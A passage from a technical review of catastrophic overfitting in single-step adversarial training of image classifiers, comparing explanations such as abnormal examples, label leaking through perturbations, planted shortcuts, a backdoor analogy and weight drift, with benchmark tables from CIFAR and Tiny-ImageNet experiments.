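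We would also see the same result if PGD training produced many abnormal examples but they did no harm. A multi-step run that collapses would be a better test. GradAlign has already been tested this way, and it stabilized Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-2 runs at 16/255. Lin and colleagues' own PGD-2 runs did not collapse at that budget, reaching 24.32% robust accuracy. Their PGD-2 training on SVHN at 12/255 did collapse, finishing with 0.02%, but they report no run that combines PGD-2 with AAER in that setting. If AAER prevented that collapse, it would be the first direct evidence that abnormal examples matter in multi-step training.

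### The retest on Tiny-ImageNet

A later retest of N-AAER seems to contradict Lin and colleagues' results on Tiny-ImageNet. N-AAER adds the penalty to N-FGSM, de Jorge and colleagues' method that uses large random noise without clipping. Pan lists the retest among the FastAT benchmark results.

| | Lin and colleagues | FastAT results in Pan |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM, robust accuracy | 20.73% ± 0.40 | 18.79% ± 0.08 |
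| N-AAER, robust accuracy | 20.92% ± 0.01 | 8.74% ± 11.65 |
| Attack | PGD-50, ten restarts | AutoAttack |
| Training length | 30 epochs | 100 epochs |
| Network tested | the final one | the best one under PGD-10 on held-out images |

The two N-AAER figures aren't directly comparable, because AutoAttack is a stronger attack than PGD. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, N-FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet scored 25.22% under PGD-50 and 18.79% under AutoAttack, so the choice of attack alone can account for a difference of about six points. The benchmark also uses label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, and averages the model's weights over time.

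Pan doesn't list the individual N-AAER runs, but the average and the spread of 11.65 points limit the possible scores. If there were two runs, they scored about 0.5% and 17.0%. If there were three, one scored about 22% and the other two between 0% and roughly 4%. Two runs seems likelier, because 22% would be higher than any method in Pan's table. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so a network would get 0.5% by guessing. In either case, at least one run failed almost completely while another did reasonably well.

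The failed N-AAER run doesn't look like an ordinary late collapse, because the benchmark's choice of network would hide one. This is why plain FGSM, which has no protection, still averaged 14.87% on Tiny-ImageNet. The N-AAER run may never have become robust, or the selection may have picked a network that appeared robust under PGD-10 but wasn't. Pan describes two CIFAR-10 runs of a different method in which the selected networks kept about 25% accuracy under PGD-50 but only 7.5% under AutoAttack.

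An overly strong penalty could also be responsible. For N-AAER at 8/255, Lin and colleagues set λ₂ to 1.5 and λ₃ to 0.15 on the CIFAR datasets, but used only 0.25 and 0.05 on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan doesn't state which weights were used, and neither do Pan and Yao. If they kept the CIFAR values, the penalty weights were three to six times those Lin and colleagues used for Tiny-ImageNet, and the ablation suggests that too strong a penalty can stop a network from learning.

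The retest was steadier on the CIFAR datasets, but it didn't reproduce the small benefit that Lin and colleagues had found. The table below shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset and source | N-FGSM | N-AAER |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues | 44.43% | 44.79% |
| CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao | 47.77% | 47.38% |
| CIFAR-100, Lin and colleagues | 22.68% | 22.93% |
| CIFAR-100, Pan and Yao | 24.86% | 22.74% |

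These results are evidence against N-AAER as a practical improvement on N-FGSM. They are much weaker evidence about the cause of the collapse, because N-FGSM doesn't collapse in these settings even without the penalty. The more relevant result is for random-start FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet, which Lin and colleagues raised from 0.00% to 19.66% by adding the penalty. The benchmark doesn't include random-start FGSM with the penalty, so the retest doesn't contradict this result.

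### Symptom or cause?

If abnormal examples cause the network to become distorted, they should appear before the distortion. *SORA* tracks an FGSM run on CIFAR-10 batch by batch, measuring gradient alignment and a new quantity, PertAlign, which is the cosine between the gradient at the start of the attack and the gradient at the finished example. Both measures began to fall at batch 3775. The FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated at around batch 3825, and the share of abnormal examples changed later than the two gradient measures. This suggests that the loss surface becomes curved first and abnormal examples follow.

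However, the definitions partly guarantee this order. The cosine between two gradients drops as soon as the gradient starts to turn, whereas an example becomes abnormal only when the curvature along the attack step is strong enough to cancel the whole predicted gain in loss. If curvature grows gradually, the cosine will drop first, whatever effect abnormal examples have later. The timing is therefore good evidence that abnormal examples don't start the distortion, but it doesn't show whether they make it worse.

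The number of abnormal examples is a good signal of the collapse, since it rises steeply when robustness falls. It is less useful as an early warning because the gradient measures change sooner. PertAlign also adds almost no computation, because it uses gradients that training already computes.

The claim that abnormal examples speed up the collapse has also not been refuted, but it has less support. The evidence is mainly that Lin and colleagues saw a delay when they left abnormal examples out, and a control run that drops examples at random could still undermine it. The penalty on the fall in loss failed, which suggests that any such effect is only part of the mechanism.

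The claim that multi-step training resists catastrophic overfitting because it generates few abnormal examples has the weakest support. Nobody has refuted it, but it lacks both a count of abnormal examples in multi-step runs and an experiment that changes their number. It is also plausible that a common cause makes abnormal examples rare and PGD training stable.

*SORA* suggests a possible common cause of abnormal examples and collapse. In a collapsed network trained with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at some attack sizes, such as 2/255, but stayed high at others, such as 6/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting and attributes it to a large, fixed attack size with little variety in the perturbations. It also finds that most abnormal examples arise when the attack uses the same step size as in training. On this view, a fixed single step produces both the abnormal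 examples and the collapse. PGD would avoid both because it takes shorter steps and produces more varied perturbations, and the scarcity of abnormal examples would not itself prevent collapse.

Researchers could distinguish between the two accounts by replacing a small share of the examples in otherwise normal PGD training with abnormal single-step examples, matching the share found in FGSM training shortly before it collapses. If the network then collapsed, the scarcity of abnormal examples would be part of what protects PGD training. If it stayed robust, their scarcity would more likely be a by-product of whatever keeps PGD training stable.

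## Fourth explanation: extra steps stop the network from reading its own perturbation

FGSM and PGD both use an image's correct label to compute the loss they try to increase, so the perturbation can carry information about the label. A network that learned to use this information could classify its training examples correctly without becoming robust, and several research groups think a shortcut of this kind causes catastrophic overfitting. If they are right, multi-step training avoids the problem because its extra gradient computations keep the network from using the shortcut.

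### Label leaking

The idea is older than the term "catastrophic overfitting". *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that networks trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM-attacked images much more accurately than unaltered ones. The paper calls this label leaking, and defines a label as leaked if the network classifies an attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when the attack did not. Other one-step attacks that use the true label had the same effect to a lesser degree. The paper suggests that such attacks change an image in a very simple and predictable way, which a network can learn to recognise.

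*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) offers a different explanation for why attacked images can be easier to classify than clean ones. In its experiments, this happened even when the attack never received the true labels. After one-step training, the gradients at the clean and perturbed images, which should have pointed the same way, were uncorrelated or even slightly negatively correlated over a range of small perturbation sizes, so a step along the clean image's gradient lowered the loss. This can happen without a label hidden in the perturbation. But if the attack used the network's predictions in place of the true labels, it still used the true label whenever the prediction was right, so the result without true labels doesn't rule out leaking.

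According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), label leaking does not occur in PGD training.

### The random-label test

The best evidence that networks read their own perturbations comes from He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They divide the information in a perturbation into what comes from the image and what comes from the network's weights, and call the second part self-information. The label affects which weights shape the gradient, so self-information can include the label. They call it self-fitting when a network learns to recognise self-information.

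They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM for 100 epochs. It collapsed at epoch 23 with a budget of 8/255 and at epoch 10 with 16/255. They then gave each image a random label *c* and computed the FGSM example for that label:

$$x_c = x + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),\,c)\big)$$

This step should make the network less likely to predict *c*. With ten classes, a random label matches an ordinary network's prediction about 10% of the time, and the attack should lower that rate. In the collapsed networks, the rate instead rose to more than 90% at 16/255 and about 40% at 8/255. At 16/255, for example, a network given a picture of a cat with a perturbation computed for "truck" nearly always predicted "truck".

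In another experiment, He and colleagues took one test image and gradually lengthened the attack step for each of the ten labels. Short steps fooled the network, consistent with the distortion that Kim and colleagues had found inside the perturbation range. Near the full step, the network predicted whichever label the attack had used. It had evidently learned to read the label from a perturbation only when the perturbation was about the size used in training.

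The 40% at 8/255, the usual budget, is stronger support than it may seem, because the perturbation has to outweigh the image in this test. In training, the image and the perturbation point to the same label, so even a faint cue in the perturbation would help.

The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. Robustness disappears abruptly, but He and colleagues found that the match rate climbed gradually with further training after the collapse. The network therefore develops much of its ability to read the perturbation after it has already collapsed. He and colleagues still consider self-fitting a primary cause, and a weak form of it could occur earlier. But we would also expect these curves if something else broke the attack first and the network then learned to exploit the broken attack.

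### One channel out of 64

If the network has learned to read perturbations, some part of it should be responsible. He and colleagues looked at the first layer, which has 64 output channels, one for each filter. After the collapse, the outputs of a few channels varied far more than before, and many other channels had become nearly inactive. The researchers removed the single channel with the highest variance and measured accuracy again. They repeated this with a wider network whose first layer has only 16 channels.

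| Network, trained at 8/255 | Clean accuracy, before and after removal | FGSM accuracy, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer, healthy | 75.2%, 74.8% | 50.0%, 47.4% |
| 18-layer, collapsed | 75.9%, about 76% | 99.3%, 13.0% |
| Wide, healthy | 76.4%, 56.5% | 51.2%, 31.7% |
| Wide, collapsed | 79.2%, 68.8% | 99.5%, 7.1% |

In the collapsed 18-layer network, nearly all the apparent resistance to FGSM depended on one channel that contributed little to accuracy on clean images. In the wide network, removing a channel had a larger effect on clean accuracy, which fell by ten points, but FGSM accuracy fell by 92 points.

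The meaning of the 13.0% depends on whether the researchers reran the attack after removing the channel. If they reused the old perturbations, these still harmed the rest of the network, and the channel had been making them helpful. If they computed new perturbations, the result shows only that the remaining network was not robust on its own.

He and colleagues then set the removed channel's weights to zero and continued training with FGSM. Robustness to PGD returned quickly and lasted for some epochs before the network collapsed again. So the channel helps maintain the collapsed state, but the network can relearn the shortcut with further training.

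Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, agree that a few channels are responsible but dispute how to find them. A channel can vary a lot simply because it carries useful information about the images, so they chose the channels whose outputs differed most between a clean image and its attacked version. In a collapsed network, only a few channels showed large differences, and they were the same ones across images.

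When they masked these channels, the network correctly classified many more of the adversarial examples computed for the unmasked network and lost only a little clean accuracy. Masking the same number of high-variance channels improved accuracy on adversarial examples less and reduced clean accuracy more. Masking too many channels greatly reduced clean accuracy, so the network doesn't divide neatly into one part for images and another for attacks.

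This finding is compatible with the table, in which removing a channel made the network worse on attacked images, if the same kind of channel can both help and hurt. A channel that can decide the network's answer by itself is useful when the training attack activates it with the right label, but dangerous when a stronger attack activates it with a wrong one.

Zhao and colleagues also intervened during training, which gives better evidence about causes. At 8/255, where their single-step method is normally stable, they added a loss term that enlarged the differences in selected channels. This term caused a collapse when they applied it to the top 10% of channels, but it had no effect at 1%, and at 20% the network failed to learn. At 12/255, where the method normally collapses, a penalty that shrank the differences prevented the collapse, but only at one of the five places in the network where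 they tried it. But this penalty, like AAER's penalty on output changes, may work simply by making the network smoother.

### Large weights in the early layers

Lin, Yu and colleagues, who had proposed the abnormal-example explanation, later turned to shortcuts too. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024), they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM at 16/255. They randomly changed the weights of one layer at a time and recorded how much the loss changed. When the network was at its most robust, changes to the early layers affected the loss less than changes to the late ones. As the collapse began, the early layers became sensitive first and ended up the most distorted.

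The researchers also computed the singular values of each layer's filters, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input. Before the collapse, these values were fairly even. Afterwards, the largest values had grown in every layer and nearly tripled in the early layers. The researchers infer that the network's answers now depend heavily on certain large weights, which they call pseudo-robust shortcuts because these weights protect only against the training attack.

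To test this, they deleted weights from the collapsed network. Deleting the largest 10% in layers 1 to 5 lowered FGSM accuracy by 22 points and raised PGD accuracy to 2.65%. Deleting small weights in the same layers had almost no effect, and deleting large ones in layers 14 to 17 had less effect than in the early layers. When they deleted weights in the early layers at random, FGSM accuracy fell from 26% to 6% as the share deleted grew, and PGD accuracy rose slightly.

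The fall in FGSM accuracy supports the claim that large early weights carry the shortcut, but the rise in PGD accuracy is much weaker evidence for it. A network that gave every image the same answer would score 10%, so a badly damaged network can gain a few points by responding less to its input, which may explain the slight gain from random deletions. In this layer study, Lin and colleagues report further gains from deleting more of the large weights, but 2.65% by itself isn't a meaningful recovery.

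Pan also traces the collapse to the weights, but to a drift that starts before robustness falls.

### Planting a shortcut in the images

A network can also take a shortcut through the images themselves. In the experiments with added class patterns, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 class a coarse wave pattern *v* in which every pixel value is +1 or −1. They added it to each image with strength β:

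$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

Where the patterns of two classes differ, their pixel values are 2β apart, so an attacker who can move each value by β can make the two patterns indistinguishable. If β is well above the budget ε, the network can classify robustly from the pattern alone. If β is well below ε, the attacker can erase the pattern or turn it into another class's. When β is close to ε, only part of the pattern survives, and the image's own content can obscure it.

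The results of FGSM training with budgets of 4/255 and 6/255 matched these three cases. Weak patterns left robustness about the same as without them, and robustness was high with strong patterns. Training collapsed only when the patterns were about as strong as the budget. The same method also produced collapses on CIFAR-100, SVHN and larger images, with a larger network, and with randomly drawn patterns.

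To find out what the networks had learned, they set β to 8/255 and ε to 6/255 and tested each network on images with the right patterns, images with no patterns, and images with patterns from the wrong classes.

| Training on the patterned images | What the network relies on |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | patterns only |
| PGD | patterns and image content |
| FGSM, before the collapse at about epoch 8 | patterns and image content |
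| FGSM, after the collapse | patterns only |

PGD training did not collapse on these images. Its network was most accurate with the right patterns and least accurate with the wrong ones, but it beat guessing even with the wrong ones, so it was still using the image content. The FGSM network behaved the same way until epoch 8, and then behaved like an ordinarily trained network. The researchers also tried to recognise the original images from each network's internal features. Accuracy kept rising under PGD training, but under FGSM training it rose at first and declined after the collapse.

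Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that networks tend to rely on easy cues and learn harder ones only while the attack forces them to. Once rising curvature makes FGSM ineffective, the network stops using the harder cues. Unlike the shortcut that He and colleagues describe, this one relies on a cue in the image rather than the perturbation. Their account explains what a network gains when the attack fails, and self-fitting describes how the network might exploit that failure.

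Ordinary photographs may also contain cues that work like the planted ones, but this is less certain. The best evidence comes from filtering the fine detail out of CIFAR-10 images. At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, this raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0% and barely affected PGD training, which went from 50.6% to 49.7%. At 16/255, FGSM training still ended at 0.0%. Fine detail therefore contributes to the collapse at 8/255, but something else must cause it at 16/255.

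### A backdoor with a weak trigger

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* compares catastrophic overfitting with two kinds of tampering with training data. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small trigger to some training images so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. To make data unlearnable, someone adds faint changes that reveal the label to every training image. A network trained on these images learns the changes and fails on clean images.

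The paper interprets the collapse as a weak-trigger version of unlearnable data. Networks trained on images with class-wide perturbations of 8/255 had 9.85% clean accuracy, no better than guessing. A network that collapsed under random-start FGSM at 16/255 still had 80.80% clean accuracy. "Weak" must mean that the FGSM perturbations predict the label less reliably, not that they are smaller, since they were the larger ones. The reason may be that they change whenever the weights do.

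If there is a trigger, perturbations for the same class should have something in common. The researchers kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and added a loss term that favours perturbations far from their class average. With this term, random-start FGSM at 16/255 no longer collapsed. Final accuracy under 50-step PGD rose from 0.00% on both datasets to 21.00% on CIFAR-10 and 10.82% on CIFAR-100. The researchers take this as confirmation that class-wide triggers exist.

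The term depends on signs, so as written its gradient is zero almost everywhere, like that of Lin and colleagues' penalty on the number of abnormal examples. The program presumably uses a smoother version, because the effect was large and appeared with two networks on both datasets. Even if it does, the term could work by making the perturbations more varied, whether or not they contained a trigger.

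Another of the paper's measurements seems to count against this explanation. The perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct in a healthy network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. If they contained a trigger that reveals the class, they should be more distinct after the collapse. According to the paper, they overlap because the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation, hidden among uninformative changes.

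It's also possible that the code differs from image to image. The same network computes and reads the perturbation, with the same image as input both times, so two images of cats could carry quite different marks for "cat". *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* suggests a mix of shared and image-specific code. After the collapse, label information from certain images also makes the network much more likely to give the intended answer on other images, so the code is at least partly shared.

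Methods for removing backdoors also work on collapsed networks, at least for a time. After one epoch of retraining on clean images, FGSM training continued without a collapse in all three runs, although the collapse tends to return, according to the paper. Retraining only the first layers failed in all three runs, but resetting those layers and then retraining the whole network succeeded. Collapsed networks also contain some weights far from their layer's average, which fits the large weights found in the layer study. Penalizing these outliers prevented the collapse, but an ordinary penalty on all large weights did not.

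### Features that classes have in common

A network that gets the label from the perturbation gains little from features that only narrow down the possible classes, such as wheels, which distinguish cars and trucks from animals but not cars from trucks. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, measured how much networks rely on such shared features. For each class, they recorded how much each feature in the last layer contributes to that class's score on attacked images. They then computed the cosine between the contributions for each pair of classes and added up the positive values. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of classes, so the maximum is 90.

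In multi-step training at 8/255, the total was 25.6 (an average of about 0.28 per pair) when the network was most robust and 9.0 (about 0.10 per pair) at the end of training. In single-step training, it fell to 2.1 (about 0.02 per pair) after the collapse. Wei and colleagues conclude that a collapsed network forgets the shared features almost completely, and that this forgetting is one of the mechanisms behind the collapse.

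The multi-step figures make it doubtful that forgetting causes the collapse. The multi-step network lost nearly two thirds of its score, yet its robust accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 42.5%, the slow decline seen in robust overfitting. Ordinary training also produces low scores, so the collapsed network's score of 2.1 may mean only that it has gone back to relying on what an ordinarily trained network uses. That would agree with what Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw on the patterned images.

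### Are the perturbations meaningless after the collapse?

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues hold a rival view of what FGSM produces once the loss is highly curved. Before the collapse, the perturbations in their experiments partly matched the planted patterns, as an effective attack on those patterns should. Afterwards the perturbations looked like noise and no longer matched, even though the network now depended on the patterns. The researchers call these later perturbations meaningless and think the network classifies attacked images correctly because the perturbations have become harmless, not because it reads information from them.

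A perturbation should raise accuracy if the network can read it, and leave accuracy about the same if it is merely harmless. The collapsed network of He and colleagues had 75.9% accuracy on clean images and 99.3% on FGSM examples, which meaningless perturbations can't explain. The random-label results are just as hard to explain that way, since noise would not make a network predict "truck". But in the backdoor paper's random-start run at 16/255, the collapsed network was slightly less accurate on FGSM-attacked test images (76.62%) than on clean ones (80.80%), as we would expect if the perturbations carried little information. Readable perturbations may therefore be more typical of plain FGSM, which uses no random start and perturbs every training image by the full step.

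He and colleagues add that meaningless perturbations can't explain the low clean accuracy of collapsed networks, especially at large budgets. This argument is only partly convincing. In the same random-start run, clean accuracy rose from 54.69% when the network was most robust to 80.80% after the collapse. But it was still well below the 94.40% that Zhao and colleagues measured for an ordinarily trained network, and training on harmless noise should have brought it closer to that.

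The two views also conflict less than they seem to. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether the perturbations matched the planted patterns, which are coarse. They also found that the perturbations consisted increasingly of fine detail after the collapse. A label encoded in fine detail would look like noise to a person and would not match a coarse pattern, but a network could still detect it.

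### How a second gradient gets in the way

FGSM computes its step to raise the loss for label *c*. If the network reads *c* from the perturbation, and so predicts *c* after the step when it did not before, the loss for *c* must have fallen instead. The loss therefore has to rise at the start of the step and fall further along, as it did when He and colleagues lengthened the step on their test image.

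PGD can respond to this drop because it recomputes the gradient at each step, which a single-step attack can't do. Once the loss for the true label begins to fall, many gradient components change sign, and the next step moves those pixel values back. An attack with short enough steps will therefore tend to leave the region where the label is readable. To exploit the shortcut, the network would need gradients that mislead the attack at every step. This is harder but not impossible. He and colleagues saw multi-step training collapse when the steps were long, and they also saw single-step training collapse when it started from a seven-step PGD perturbation.

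This argument makes the fourth explanation depend on the first, because extra steps block the shortcut by keeping the attack accurate on a curved loss. He and colleagues would reverse this and say that GradAlign, the gradient-alignment penalty, works because it stops the network from using self-information. As evidence, they report that aligning the gradient at the image with the gradient at its FGSM example did not prevent the collapse. But in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, the older penalty CURE, which compares the gradients at the same two points, did prevent it. CURE also penalises differences in the gradients' length, which may be why the results differ.

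Random starts and extra steps can leave the perturbation's pattern of signs almost intact, which contradicts the simpler argument that they scramble the perturbation until the label is hard to recover. With a random start and the recommended step of 1.25ε, even a pixel value that starts at −ε and moves up ends at +0.25ε. Every pixel value therefore finishes on the side of the original to which the gradient pointed, and the network can still read the full pattern of signs. With PGD-2, the same holds for every pixel value whose two steps go in the same direction. The random start decides the outcome only where the gradient changes sign between the steps, which rarely happens if the loss is nearly linear.

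The backdoor paper's comparison of FGSM and PGD training is consistent with this. Within a class, the PGD perturbations were more alike than the FGSM ones, so a cue to the class should have been at least as easy to find in them. Yet the network's predictions within a class were much more uniform under FGSM training. The paper concludes that a single step causes the collapse by restricting the attack's directions, but its similarity measurements show that the FGSM perturbations were more varied.

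The claim that PGD training stops a network from reading the label in its perturbations is supported mostly by argument rather than experiment. The planted-pattern experiments show that PGD training keeps a network from relying on an easy cue in the images, but they don't test cues in the perturbation. He and colleagues ran the random-label test on networks trained with FGSM. Running it throughout PGD training, with both FGSM and PGD perturbations, would show whether PGD-trained networks never learn to read the label or learn to read it only from FGSM perturbations.

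## Fifth explanation: the multi-step loss detects a weight drift that the single-step loss misses

The earlier explanations concern the attack and its examples, whereas Pan examines the network's weights. Pan argues that the weights drift into catastrophic overfitting because the single-step training loss barely changes as they move, so training doesn't correct them. A loss computed with a stronger attack should rise during the same drift. If it does, multi-step training would correct the weights before the network lost its robustness.

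### The collapse at intervals of 100 batches

Measurements taken once per epoch miss most of a collapse. In plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Pan therefore saved two versions of the network every 100 batches. One had the current weights *w*, and the other had their running average, which the program updated after every batch:

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w$$

This average changes slowly. Weights from the latest 100 batches make up only 5% of it, while those more than 2,000 batches old (about five epochs) still make up 37%.

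Before each test, Pan recomputed the network's batch normalisation statistics on 4,096 training images. The network uses these statistics to rescale its internal signals, and with the old ones, the averaged network does no better than guessing.

Two successive checkpoints of the current weights show how much changed in 100 batches.

| Measure | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
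| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The running average of the weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44–46% and a cosine of at least 0.75 throughout. In three runs that Pan tracked more closely, the cosine for the current weights fell from 0.79 to 0.32 before PGD-10 accuracy dropped, which gave some warning.

The images also failed at different times. Of the held-out images that the network classified robustly at first, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The healthy network had tended to classify these images by a narrow margin. The median gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score was 1.02 for the early failures and 1.62 for the others. A second, independently trained network failed on the images in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.48). Robustness was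 therefore probably declining for some time before it fell sharply.

### A path along which the loss stays nearly flat

Pan then tested the weights that lie between the average and the current ones. For 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, Pan moved in a straight line from one to the other:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w-\bar w), \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

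At each point, Pan recomputed the FGSM examples and measured the training loss and the PGD-10 accuracy. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along every line. On the six lines from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69–77% of its value, and the steepest drop began 60–80% of the way along. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed end, so the network had not found a better solution to its training problem.

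Pan calls a direction *v* blind if moving the weights along it barely changes the training loss *L* but greatly changes the PGD-10 accuracy *R*:

$$|L(w+\alpha v)-L(w)|\le a\,\alpha, \qquad |R(w+\alpha v)-R(w)|\ge b\,\alpha, \qquad b\gg a$$

Relative to their own levels, *R* changed about ten times as much as *L* in these tests.

That ratio makes the loss look flatter than it is. Pan follows the training settings of Pan and Yao, which include label smoothing with a factor of 0.4. In the usual form of smoothing, the target for a CIFAR-10 image is 64% for the correct class and 4% for each of the others. With these targets, the loss can't fall below about 1.44, and a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. If the smoothed loss was around 1.9, a change of 7.5% would be 0.14, or a sixth of the distance between 1.44 and 2.30. The training loss changes much less along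 the path than robustness does, but it may still have a modest slope.

### Why training does not reverse the drift

Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. With a learning rate η, the expected movement along *v* in one update is

$$-\eta\,\nabla L\cdot v$$

If *L* barely changes along *v*, this is close to zero, so training does not bring the weights back. Pan concludes that random differences between batches make the weights drift along *v*, but presents this as an informal argument, not a proof.

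The interpolation test doesn't measure quite the right quantity for this argument. A weight update follows the slope of the loss with the adversarial examples held fixed, but Pan recomputed the examples at every point. Suppose the weights move from *w* to *w′* and the FGSM perturbation changes from δ to δ′. The measured change in loss is then

$$\big[L(w',x+\delta)-L(w,x+\delta)\big]+\big[L(w',x+\delta')-L(w',x+\delta)\big]$$

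Gradient descent responds only to changes of the first kind. If the attack gets weaker along the path, the second bracket is negative, so the first could be positive even when the total is zero. Gradient descent could then push the model towards the robust weights even though the total is flat. Repeating the test with fixed examples would show whether this happens.

A similar problem affects Pan's illustration of a blind direction, which is a change to the last layer that widens the margin of the highest-scoring class without changing any answers. Ordinary cross-entropy becomes almost flat as the margin of a correct answer grows. But with label smoothing of 0.4, the loss is lowest at a margin of just under 3 (if the other classes have equal scores) and rises beyond that, so training would resist any further widening.

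Single-step training can also recover on its own. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) tested a network every 10 batches during a 30-epoch run of random-start FGSM that seemed never to have collapsed, and found that its robustness had dropped suddenly and returned within a few batches. They think random starts sometimes let the attack find a harmful direction again. A single-step loss can therefore sometimes push the weights back, although this may not apply to Pan's plain FGSM runs, which had no random start.

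Random wandering also describes plain FGSM training poorly, since Pan says the weights there keep drifting in the same direction. The argument doesn't identify what causes this bias. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* attributes the collapse to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian, the second derivatives of the loss taken once with respect to the image and once with respect to the weights. When these derivatives are large, a small weight update can greatly change the attack direction. This could explain why the cosine falls so quickly, but it doesn't by itself explain the bias.

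### Where the weights go

Pan found that the weights changed throughout much of the network. Eight convolutional layers in its later half accounted for 58% of the squared change. PGD-10 accuracy was 40.9% before the collapse and 4.3% after it. Restoring the parts that had changed most to their earlier values raised accuracy only to 13.3%.

This does not necessarily conflict with the layer study by Lin and colleagues, who found the worst distortion in the early layers. The last two of the network's four stages contain more than 90% of its weights, so they would account for most of the change even if it were spread evenly across all the weights. The early layers could change less in total and still do more damage.

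An earlier experiment tested whether the collapse requires the weights to leave their previous path. In *Subspace Adversarial Training*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2021) saved a network's weights twice per epoch before the collapse and extracted the 80 main directions in which the weights had moved. They then retrained the network from its starting point, letting the weights move only along combinations of those directions. Single-step training no longer collapsed. This supports an explanation in terms of weights, though restricting millions of weights to 80 directions also prevents many other changes.

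They also measured the size of each image's gradient with respect to the weights, using a fixed batch. The average size was nearly constant until the collapse, when it rose abruptly. Gradients from different images can largely cancel out, so a small overall gradient doesn't mean that the network has settled. However, clean accuracy on their training images fell at the collapse, so the rise that Pan measured may not be general.

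### What a multi-step loss would do

Pan did not run this analysis on PGD training, so applying it to multi-step training is an inference. PGD-10 accuracy falls steeply on the way to the collapsed weights, so the loss on PGD-10 examples almost certainly rises. If PGD finds nearly the worst perturbation in the box, small changes in the perturbation hardly affect the loss. The second bracket above is then close to zero for a small movement of the weights, so the update responds to almost the whole rise and would push the weights back towards the robust region.

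The push might be weak at first, because much of the fall in accuracy happens late on the path. The push also depends on the attack staying accurate as the loss begins to curve. This explanation therefore relies on the first, and adds a reason why small departures from a robust solution don't accumulate.

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a stronger attack can push the weights back. After seeing random-start training recover, they trained another network with FGSM starting from the unaltered image, and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robust accuracy on held-out images suddenly dropped. The network collapsed several times and recovered each time. In a version of the method with random starts, a network tested immediately after such a recovery had 39.41% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

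This shows that PGD training can repair a collapse, but not that it normally prevents one by correcting small drifts. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* reports that brief retraining on clean images can also repair a collapse, so recovery doesn't require a strong attack.

Measurements during PGD training are less direct. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured an early rise in curvature under both methods, which levelled off only under PGD. We would expect this if both methods began to drift and only PGD corrected the drift, but curvature doesn't show which way the weights moved. PGD evidently doesn't correct every harmful movement, since averaging the weights in Pan and Yao's benchmark raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49%.

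To test this explanation directly, researchers could take a network from an FGSM run shortly before it collapses, then continue training one copy with FGSM and another with PGD-10 on the same batches, saving checkpoints of both often. They would find the direction in which the FGSM copy's weights drift, then measure how far each copy moves along it and whether the next update moves the weights further or back. They would also deliberately move the PGD copy's weights a short way in that direction. If the explanation is right, PGD training would reverse the displacement, while FGSM training would not. If the PGD copy stayed robust without reversing the displacement, its robustness would need another explanation.

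### Three short steps can miss the collapse

A multi-step loss doesn't always rise along the path. In Pan's FGSM run, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 accuracy collapsed. The three-step attack had become almost harmless because the gradients no longer led it to the perturbations that fooled the network. A loss computed with this attack would probably have fallen along the path, so it would not have pushed the weights back.

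Pan used the three-step attack only to test a network trained with FGSM. Training with that attack from the beginning might keep the weights away from this state. Still, a PGD test with too few steps can mislead anyone monitoring single-step training, because it can make a collapsed network look more robust than before.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the distortion that Kim and colleagues described. If collapsed networks fail partway along the FGSM direction, steps of 2/255 should find some of those failures. The random start or a difference between the networks may explain why they didn't, but Pan doesn't test either explanation.

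### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan applied it to a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without resets, compared with none of four with resets, which averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

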